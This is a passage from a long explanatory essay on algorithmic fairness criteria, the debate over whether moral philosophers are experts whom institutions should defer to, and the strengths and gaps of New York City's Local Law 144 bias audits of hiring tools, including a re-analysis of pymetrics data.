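Buijsman applies the method to a study of mortgage applications by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. They trained a model to reduce bias against Black applicants, and the gap in approval rates fell from 17.4% to 1.46%. The number of Black applicants who received loans rose from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell by 36%. But the overall false positive rate rose by 362%. The new model is a clear improvement by the standard of demographic parity. It is an improvement under the difference principle only if Black applicants end up better off after counting those who default. The study did not report enough for Buijsman to tell, but he suspects that they would be worse off.

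For jobs and education, fair equality of opportunity takes priority, and Buijsman recommends demographic parity or a version of it that allows for legitimate differences. Healthcare could fall under either principle, since people need good health to take up opportunities. Rawls's principles could therefore support either equal false negative rates or demographic parity for a diagnostic tool. More fundamentally, the difference principle doesn't match criteria that require equal error rates, because it concerns how well off the worst-off are in absolute terms. It favours fewer harmful errors for them, whether or not the rates are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints, but leaves open whether non-comparative complaints are about fairness at all.

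The philosopher Sune Holm starts from John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. When people have equal claims to something that cannot go to all of them, such as a kidney, one can treat them fairly by giving them equal chances. Holm applies this to error rates. If all defendants who would not reoffend have an equal claim to release, equal false positive rates seem to give them equal chances of it.

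Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that a group's error rate is not any individual's chance of error. Many algorithms are deterministic, meaning a person's data fully determine the result, so that person's chance of a false positive is either zero or one. In the coin case, the false positive rate in room A is 30%, but no one there whose coin landed tails had a 30% chance of a wrong prediction. The three with coins labelled 0.75 were certain to get one, and the seven with coins labelled 0.125 were certain not to. Even when chance plays a part, equal error rates by race and by sex can still leave Black women with worse chances. Castro and Loi think that Holm may be right that fair chances matter, but that his argument needs a different link between chances and error rates.

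Both attempts also depend on the theory one starts with. *Relative notions of fairness*, another chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, describes six accounts of why discrimination is wrong. Loi and Christen suggest scoring each algorithm on six moral principles and weighting the scores by how likely each principle is to be true. Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the weights, and that choosing between whole moral theories may be harder than choosing between two kinds of error.

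### What a court could take from the debate

A county choosing a tool for pretrial release could avoid some mistakes by reading this work. Hedden, Long and Fleisher agree that unequal false positive rates do not prove a tool unfair and that calibration does not prove it fair. The county would also have reason to refuse a repair that equalizes error rates by flagging more innocent people. But it would get conflicting advice on what to require instead. Long would require calibrated scores and an appropriate cut-off, while Grant would require equal error rates among people equally qualified for release. Fleisher would examine the false positive rates first and then look for their cause.

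Recent papers have not narrowed the options. Nielsen and Stewart's *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024) proposes Spanning, a weaker form of calibration that is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, part of a 2025 exchange about what remains feasible given the impossibility results, gives feasibility an important but limited role. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive algorithm with one that processes camera footage. The two seem morally different even if their false positive rates are equal, so the paper rejects purely statistical criteria. It also rejects criteria based on the causal influence of race, because race affects the output of both systems. It finds the same fault in Hellman's later work on compounding injustice, because the argument there against the predictive system applies equally to the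 cameras. The paper proposes a new counterfactual test instead.

Researchers who build and study these tools still use criteria that Hedden rejected as requirements. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) measures fairness by demographic parity and equalized odds. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tells practitioners to choose between ethical trade-offs based on context. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) observes that the choice is often left to the designer.

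Even if everyone accepted calibration, the county would still need a cut-off for detention. Under Long's formula, the cut-off is 0.8 if a needless detention is four times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. Long says that weighing defendants' rights against the risk of harm to others would take a full moral theory, which he does not offer.

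## Do ethicists have expertise that others should defer to?

A county that received conflicting advice from philosophers might still want to let one of them decide, because people who study moral questions for a living may answer them better than county officials do. Whether the county should defer depends on what ethicists are better at.

Ethicists might be right about moral questions more often than other people. They might reason better, noticing a hidden assumption or a step that does not follow. Or they might just know the arguments and objections that others have already made. If ethicists were right more often, and the county could tell, it would have a reason to give an ethicist authority over the choice. Better reasoning and knowledge of the arguments justify only including an ethicist in the discussion, because officials can use both without adopting the ethicist's conclusion.

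Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, similarly distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. Strong experts know the correct moral position and reliably infer true conclusions from it, while weak experts know several positions that might be correct and reliably work out what follows from each. A weak expert could tell the county which detention cut-off follows from a given view of how bad each kind of mistake is, but only a strong expert would know which view is correct.

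### Singer's case for moral experts

In the first half of the twentieth century, several leading British philosophers said they had no moral guidance to offer. C. D. Broad wrote in 1940 that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. A. J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, and that people are mistaken to look to moral philosophers for guidance.

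Peter Singer challenged this view in a short 1972 article, "Moral Experts". *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) returns to its argument that training in philosophy gives people a better understanding of moral concepts and of the logic of moral argument, which protects them from confusion. Philosophers can also think about moral questions full-time. Singer concluded that it would be surprising if they were not generally better at reaching the right answers. Critics have mostly attacked the step from better reasoning to better answers.

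Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends moral philosophers' expertise by comparing people with their own future selves. Someone deciding how much to give to charity may gather facts, consider similar cases, check for self-interest and talk to people whose judgment they respect, because they expect to judge better afterwards. Moral philosophers make the same preparations for longer, with more training, a literature to draw on and colleagues who look for mistakes. If preparation makes a person more reliable, Lohmar argues, philosophers should be more reliable than the average person. He does not claim that they are as reliable as doctors or engineers, or that others must defer to them. A layperson who learns that an expert disagrees should at least think again.

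This is a good argument for preferring a philosopher's view to a first impression, but a weaker one for preferring it to the view of officials who have spent months on a question, because they have prepared too. Long and Grant both prepared and still reached different answers about error rates.

Singer's own work shows why careful reasoners can still disagree. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes. Yet they do not condemn people who fail to spend a similar sum on saving a child in a poor country. Singer argues that these beliefs conflict, but accepts that such an argument only leaves people to choose which belief to give up. Few people would restore consistency by deciding that it is not wrong to let the child in the pond drown, but logic alone does not rule that out.

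### Archard's objection and the replies

The best-known reply to the idea of moral experts is David Archard's *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011). Archard rejects four common reasons for scepticism: that moral philosophers disagree too much, that nobody can clearly identify the experts, that morality is not objective, and that ordinary people do not follow experts' advice. *Rethinking Moral Expertise* (Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley, 2014) sets out his own reason. Archard defines expertise as a command of knowledge that other people lack. He argues that moral philosophers cannot claim this because they are committed to some version of common-sense morality, the maxims that ordinary people already know and use every day.

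Christopher Cowley makes a similar point about euthanasia. The main arguments are well known, and a philosopher who decides that one consideration outweighs another relies on intuition like everyone else.

Archard is too quick to infer equal skill from shared starting points. Hedden's coin case relies on ordinary intuitions about fairness, but few people would have thought of it or seen which criteria it counts against. Cowley's point is harder to answer. Someone still has to weigh the arguments once they have been made, and it is unclear how philosophical training helps with that.

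Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, rejects the argument from common-sense morality. He also believes that others should follow moral philosophers' advice, although Priaulx and colleagues note that he admits giving no specific argument for this. *The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) answers both Archard and Cowley with the more modest claim that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, but that this expertise is useful only in a fairly limited class of cases. Bernward Gesang had earlier called moral philosophers "semi-experts", whose judgments are better founded than most but open to criticism from anyone with different intuitions. He would put philosophers on political committees without giving them the last word.

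According to Priaulx and colleagues, much of this dispute comes from confusing expertise with authority. Davis, in *How Applied Should Applied Ethics Be?*, also notes that all four contributions to a debate in the journal *Bioethics* treated moral expertise partly as authority to tell people what to do. Without that assumption, the two sides are close. Archard wants philosophers to advise and coach people until they can see for themselves why one judgment is better. He thinks this also prepares citizens for democratic self-government. Priaulx and colleagues find little difference in substance between Archard's proposal and that of Singer or Gesang. They regard philosophers as specialists within a larger community of moral decision-makers, many of whom have never studied philosophy.

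The confusion may also explain some of the hostility to the idea. William R. Smith has suggested that philosophers doubt moral expertise because they think it conflicts with liberal-democratic values, and *Liberal–democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise* examines that suggestion. Smith sees no conflict, and there need not be one if experts advise and leave the decisions to others.

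*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagree about what the expertise consists of. The survey measures philosophers' opinion of their own profession, so it gives outsiders little reason to defer to them.

### Why moral deference seems odd

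Suppose a statistician tells a judge that 60% of defendants with a certain score will reoffend. Nobody will object if the judge accepts the figure without being able to derive it. But if the judge then detains those defendants only because an ethicist said that 60% was high enough, something seems to have gone wrong. According to the philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan, philosophers who write about moral advice widely agree that there is something objectionable about simply accepting it, and even those who defend the practice think there is an objection to overcome.

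*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* presents this as a puzzle for moral realism, roughly the view that there are objective moral truths. If realism is true, there are moral experts, and deferring to them should not be suspicious, yet it seems to be. The paper proposes that moral deference is suspicious in the same way as deferring to an epistemic peer, someone no better placed to answer the question than oneself. On this account, the judge is wrong to treat the ethicist as better placed to say how much risk justifies detention.

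Mintz-Woo reviews other explanations. Some philosophers think people who do the right thing only because they were told to don't get full moral credit. Others think nobody can gain moral knowledge just by taking another person's word. These explanations matter more for an individual's conscience than for a public body. A defendant wants the county to choose the right cut-off, whether or not the officials deserve credit for it.

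The lack of any test is a bigger problem for a public body. A county can check a statistician's forecast against later arrests, but it has no similar way to check an ethicist's judgment of how bad a needless detention is. *Limitations of Computational Morality* raises the same difficulty for AI systems that would imitate human moral experts, since there is no agreed ground truth to train them on. Mintz-Woo adds that even if one group held true moral beliefs more often than others, nobody would have a generally reliable way to identify it.

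Institutions do sometimes require people to accept an outside moral judgment. *Are there moral experts*, a podcast interview with the philosopher Sarah McGrath, mentions that scientists must submit research on human participants to a review board because they are not trusted to judge its ethics themselves. This rule can be justified even if board members have no special moral insight, because scientists have a stake in their own studies and the board is supposed to be independent. AI developers have a similar stake in their own products.

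### Experiments on philosophers' verdicts

In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found no sign that philosophers are less affected than other people by irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases. One might expect a difference if training improves moral verdicts. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they then looked for conditions under which expertise would help.

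The study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two versions of the trolley problem on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In the Switch version, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other version was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path.

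Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one scenario, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them, while Program B had a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving no one. Some participants read how many people would be saved, and others read how many would die. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe the case.

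Order clearly affected the ratings. Across the whole sample, the average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.62). The effect was smaller for Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18). The study was large enough to detect even a small difference between groups, but it did not find that philosophers were less affected than the others. Among philosophy professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. Among the other philosophers, 42% and 52% did. The larger shift among the specialists may be due to chance.

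Wording had an even larger effect. In the first disaster scenario they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the outcomes were worded as deaths, but only 32% did when the same outcomes were worded as lives saved. The figures for non-philosophers were 83% and 43%. Participants told to reflect took almost twice as long to answer, but order and wording affected them just as much. Philosophers who already knew the problems, considered themselves experts on them, or had held a stable opinion beforehand were no less affected.

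One criticism is that the answers may have been rational. David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that, if so, the wording should have influenced the second scenario in the same way, but answers there moved closer to an even split. They would also expect a smaller effect among experts who knew the numbers were exact.

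A later study is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), Horvath and Wiegmann describe an experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five framing effects. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disaster problem again produced the largest effect. In a case about diverting a shark from five swimmers towards one, describing the result as saving the five or killing the one had a significant influence only on laypeople. Wiegmann accepted in the discussion below the article that this result would not remain significant after correcting for testing several effects. The study also found no sign that people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves, a bias that earlier research had reported in philosophers.

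These experiments tested quick reactions to short written cases. Fifteen seconds of reflection is far shorter than the long preparation Lohmar describes, and a position that has survived years of criticism may be more stable. Still, the results are a reason not to ask an ethicist for a verdict alone on a fairness trade-off. A tool that catches 400 of 500 true cases also misses 100, and an ethicist might find it more acceptable if the report mentions only the 400.

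The experiments provide much less evidence about philosophers' skill at analysis. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier studies in which philosophers did better than others on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students were better at evaluating arguments and evidence. But irrelevant factors may also influence the principles that philosophers endorse. In the 2012 study, either 62% or 46% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, depending on the order of the cases they had read earlier. The 2015 study did not replicate this result. However, 32% of the philosophers in that study who had read Drop thought it morally better to harm someone face to face than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Non-philosophers showed no detectable shift. Philosophers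 may be quicker to adjust their principles to fit a verdict they have just given. If so, a well-argued defence of a verdict does not show that the argument came first.

### Philosophers on public commissions

Philosophers who advise governments have to consider what people will do with their arguments. Dan Brock faced this problem as a staff philosopher on the President's Commission, a US body that studied ethical problems in medicine between 1978 and 1983. *Truth and consequences* (Mitchell, Cribb and Entwistle, 2023) discusses the account he published in 1987.

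The commission was preparing a report on withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Many commissioners believed that killing is much worse than letting die, and that a doctor who withdraws treatment only lets the patient die. Brock agreed that withdrawal was sometimes permissible but thought their reasons were unsound. If he had convinced them that the distinction did not matter, they might have decided that withdrawing treatment was wrong and recommended a worse policy. Staff therefore let some bad arguments pass, avoided views that might damage their credibility, and framed proposals to appeal to the people with power.

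Brock thought that philosophers in government were right to put consequences first, but that doing so required manipulative attitudes towards others and some carelessness with the truth. He concluded that philosophers should work in policy only for limited periods and keep their main base in universities. An adviser on fairness could face the same conflict if they wanted a court to stop using COMPAS but thought that unequal false positive rates were a bad reason to stop. They would have to decide whether to tell the judges that the reason was bad.

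Frances Kamm thinks a philosopher in this position should instead act as an educator who tells commissioners about the problems with their views, explains her own conclusion, and presents reasonable arguments she does not accept, even if the resulting policy is worse. Mitchell and colleagues do not go quite so far, but they think a process that regularly rewards manipulation is bad and that philosophers should try to change it from within. Kamm's rule is more useful to anyone who relies on a philosopher's reasoning, because commissioners cannot assess an argument their adviser has withheld.

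Brock (1995) argues in *Public Moral Discourse* that commissions should not simply apply a philosopher's theory, because philosophers do not agree on which theory is correct or on how to identify it. Simple theories such as consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, conflict with many considered moral judgments. More complex theories fit those judgments better but often give no clear answer when important values conflict, which is when a commission most needs one. Brock thinks that professional ethicists and ordinary people reason about moral issues in fundamentally the same way, though ethicists have more training in evaluating arguments. He also doubts that commissioners can settle a moral question by voting. He writes that it would be odd for a commission to find by 6 votes to 5 that patients have a moral right to refuse life-sustaining treatment.

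Nearly all US states adopted the President's Commission's definition of death. Brian and Cook‐Deegan (2017) report in *What's the Use?* that the recommendations of an earlier commission, established in 1974 to consider research with human subjects, became regulations and had an enormous practical impact. But professional ethicists were typically a small minority on these commissions, so these successes are not evidence that philosophers reach better verdicts on their own.

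Philosophers who sit on ethics committees tend to describe their role modestly. Gauckler (2021), in *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, interviewed eight who had served on German committees that review medical and stem cell research. They generally did not see themselves as experts who could tell other members what was right. They mentioned checking texts for clarity and coherence, sorting out positions, and noticing when a discussion had fixed on one value and neglected another. Several thought their most useful contribution was to read the patient information as someone without medical training. They also largely agreed that a utilitarian and a Kantian would do the same work on a committee. The sample is small, and these committees mostly apply established rules, so the finding may not apply to a panel that has to choose between rival fairness criteria.

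### Ethicists inside AI companies

An ethicist employed by an AI company probably faces a harder version of Brock's problem. Brock worked for a public commission and could return to his university, whereas a company's ethicist depends on an employer that profits from the system under review. Arguing for a product to be delayed or withdrawn could harm the ethicist's career as well as their influence. Outsiders should therefore judge how much weight to give the ethicist's approval by the terms of the job, such as whether the ethicist may publish a dissent and whether managers can overrule it in private.

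In *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) object that any engineer with a data set can build a notion of fairness into a system without allowing for disagreement. They argue that a system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the particular setting and give the people affected a way to accept or reject it. Even a fully independent ethicist would meet only part of this standard, because they could help to write the justification but could not give or refuse consent on other people's behalf.

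## What do auditors decide when they measure bias?

A bias audit examines a system for differences between groups, measured against a stated standard. The auditor counts how many people in each group the system selected, flagged or got wrong. A second auditor with the same data and standard should get the same figures, and neither needs moral authority to do so. A county can therefore check an auditor's arithmetic, although it cannot check whether an ethicist is right about how much risk justifies detention.

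Measurement of this kind has a good record of exposing bias. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill on AI auditing, gives two examples. In the 1980s, an audit found that American Airlines' booking program, which other airlines also used, listed American's flights first in every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. Regulators later addressed the problem. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the company's image-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter confirmed it.

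In hiring, the standard is harder to state. Someone has to decide which groups to compare, which outcome to count, and which group to use as the benchmark. They also have to decide whether to combine different jobs and employers, what to do about applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and how large a gap has to be before it matters. The same records can suggest bias or not, depending on these choices. New York City has set some of them by law and left others to auditors, so its audits offer a way to see how much each choice matters.

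### How New York City's audits work

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. A vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer remains responsible for it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation. Enforcement began in July 2023.

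The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, they also cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates two figures for each group:

selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

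In the city's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the impact ratio for women is 0.98. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. The auditor calculates a ratio for each of the two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios in all.

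New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. US federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a 2025 executive order has put the legal doctrine behind it under scrutiny. Under Local Law 144, an employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.3 may publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency enforces the city's own discrimination law.

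By requiring impact ratios, the city also chose demographic parity as a fairness criterion, because the ratios all equal 1 only when the tool satisfies it. The auditor does not have to find out which applicants would have done the job well, so the required figures cannot show whether the tool rejects more good candidates from one group than from another. In the city's other worked example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the required calculation does not test whether that score is relevant to the work.

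### Small groups, benchmarks and cut-offs

In the city's first example, the lowest ratio by race is 0.84, for Black applicants. When the auditor combines race and sex, the lowest is 0.79, for Native American women. The tool selected 7 of these 17 women and 215 of 412 white men. Selecting one more of the women would have raised their ratio to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. These women make up 0.7%, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, although the summary would still have to give their number and selection rate.

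Leaving out such a small group makes statistical sense, since one decision can change the result so much, but the same groups tend to be left out of audit after audit. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the Local Law 144 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. The reports often lacked impact ratios for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Nearly all the auditors considered only the categories the law lists, which don't include age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues discuss research by Groves and colleagues that links this narrow focus to industry lobbying.

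Auditors interpreted the benchmark rule differently, often disagreeing about which groups could serve as the benchmark. If the most selected group is always the benchmark, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1. The choice of benchmark affects every other group's ratio. A group with a selection rate of 45% has a ratio of 0.9 if the benchmark group's rate is 50%, but 0.75 if it is 60%.

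For scoring tools, the law uses the median score as the cut-off, but employers set their own. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report disparities across the whole range of scores.

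The result also depends on whether an auditor counts successes or failures. A tool that advances 98% of men and 90% of women has an impact ratio of 0.92, well above four-fifths. But it rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so women are five times as likely to be turned away. The law defines the ratio using selections, so only someone who looks at the underlying rates would notice this difference.

### Missing and invented data

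Applicants often decline to give their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several it was missing for far more applicants than had supplied it. The auditor must report how many people have missing data but leaves them out of the calculation. The city forbids auditors to infer the missing information with software.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest selection rates that each group could have had. If x applicants are of unknown race, and all of them belong to the group in question, its true selection rate lies between

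selected / (applied + x) and (selected + x) / (applied + x)

The city's worked example includes 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. The tool selected 170 of the 390 applicants known to be Black. If the 250 were all Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 27% to 66%, and the impact ratio, which the example gives as 0.84, could be from 0.51 to 1.27.

If everyone who left a form blank belonged to one group, 70% of the ratios for which Gerchick and colleagues could calculate a range might really be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to be true. On the more plausible assumption that people of unknown race and sex divide among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure is still 28%.

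When an employer has too little data from actual use, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports relied on it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group. Both count as bias audits on an employer's website, but the first shows nothing about how the tool treats real applicants, and the second probably shows very little.

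Even with these gaps, 53% of the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men with women alone. The 53% figure seems to conflict with *Null Compliance*, an earlier analysis by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), which found that 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The samples differ, but the first figure is also a share of audits, while the second is a share of ratios. A full audit contains 23 ratios, so many audits will have a low one even if low ratios are rare. People could therefore quote the share of ratios to reassure the public or the share of audits to raise concern.

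Some companies claimed more than their data supported. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure. Published audits may also show better results than audits overall, because an employer that dislikes a result can stop using the tool and publish nothing.

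### What the pymetrics totals concealed

Local Law 144 allows an auditor to combine data from many employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. This gives larger samples and helps employers with few applicants. But it can also hide problems, as the case of pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software, shows.

Applicants for a job at one of the company's clients play 12 or 16 online games, which measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, the models recommend 58% of applicants for a position. Employers are likely to reject the rest without looking at their applications.

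Two earlier studies had been reassuring. In a 2021 study funded by pymetrics, Christo Wilson and colleagues inspected seven of the company's models and found that the training process constrained the models to avoid adverse impact. In 2023, researchers from pymetrics compared selection rates across all applications and found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US employment law. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote both papers.

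Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, then obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications. About 3.4 million people had submitted them between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They began with the totals, as the company had. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, which agreed with the company's conclusion.

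US guidelines on hiring, however, assess discrimination job by job. A total can hide a disparity in one job if the group does well in another, as in this invented example:

| | Group X selected | Group Y selected | Y's rate divided by X's |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Second job | 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.2 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.9 |

Applicants from group Y were much less likely to get through for the first job, but the combined ratio of 0.9 would raise no concern. The second employer's preference for group Y does not help someone who applied only for the first job.

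Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. For the second condition they used a standard test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group of interest, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is their combined selection rate. A gap counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. In the first invented job, z is 2.9, so the job would count as having adverse impact. For both jobs together, z is 1.0, so the gap is not significant. The gap for the 17 Native American women in the city's example is not significant either (z = 0.9), although their ratio is below 0.8.

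Anyone who tests hundreds of positions will get some false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this by applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results that count as significant. They could test only positions for which enough applicants had disclosed their race:

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
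|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Even after correction, about 26% of applications from Black applicants (39,986) and about 15% of those from Asian applicants (115,317) went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black candidates and 29,320 from Asian candidates would have gone forward. Grouping the jobs by occupation hid nearly all of this adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering still had ratios below 0.8, for Black and Asian applicants.

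Whether to apply the correction is a judgment, and for 54 positions it determines whether the auditor reports adverse impact against Black applicants. Researchers have good reason to apply it when they are estimating how common adverse impact is. But Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to the EEOC, which can choose which employers to investigate. A false alarm at that stage leads to an inquiry rather than a penalty.

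The earlier studies' figures could still be correct because, as in the COMPAS dispute, the two sides measured different things. Inspecting seven models was also a weak test of a product with hundreds of them. Even a random sample of seven of the 772 positions would have had about a 46% chance of including none with adverse impact against Black applicants.

The new results also do not prove that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the models selected good workers, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not see the employers' final decisions. Other vendors' tools may behave differently.

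Separating the positions also leaves less data for each test. Bommasani and colleagues had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants in fewer than half of the 1,746 positions. About 62% of applicants had not identified themselves as members of any of the four groups in the study. The researchers think their figures understate the problem as a result.

Even so, the total is a poor substitute, because it can also suggest a disparity that no employer caused. Suppose one employer accepts 60% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20%. If 80 people from group X apply to the first employer and 20 to the second, and group Y does the reverse, the combined ratio is 0.54 even though each employer treated the groups identically. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact separately for each position. New York City's guidance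 does not require this, and its first worked example merges data from several employers.

### Who checks that employers comply?

Even when an audit can be checked, it may not be. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 had been ineffective. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

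These were possible breaches of the law's requirements, not findings that the tools were biased. The gap is still striking, since checking a published summary against a list of requirements should be easy. According to the Comptroller, city officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city agreed to most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate.

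Officials could review only employers that had published something. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while more than 98% used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The difference does not measure how many employers broke the rules, because the law doesn't cover all of that software and not every company hires in New York.

New York City's audit requirement covers an automated employment tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a score and an interview equal weight can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders usually cannot see the weights. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit does not show whether the employer has broken the law. Employers therefore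 largely decide whether to measure bias at all. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Who pays the auditor, and who supplies the data?

Under Local Law 144, the employer or vendor can choose the auditor. The rules exclude auditors with a stake in the company, but they allow the company to pay for the audit and decide whether to hire the same firm the next year. New York City does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which companies look for an auditor who will give them a favourable result. This is easier because auditors have many defensible choices. To please a client, an auditor could choose a convenient time period, combine jobs and leave out small groups without falsifying any numbers.

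Independence is of limited use if auditors cannot get access to the system and its data. The published audits usually did not state what the auditor had been able to examine, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that they had serious difficulty getting the data they needed. An auditor who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can calculate impact ratios but may be unable to find their cause. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that future laws could require companies to let auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, which would not have to reveal the model's internal parameters.

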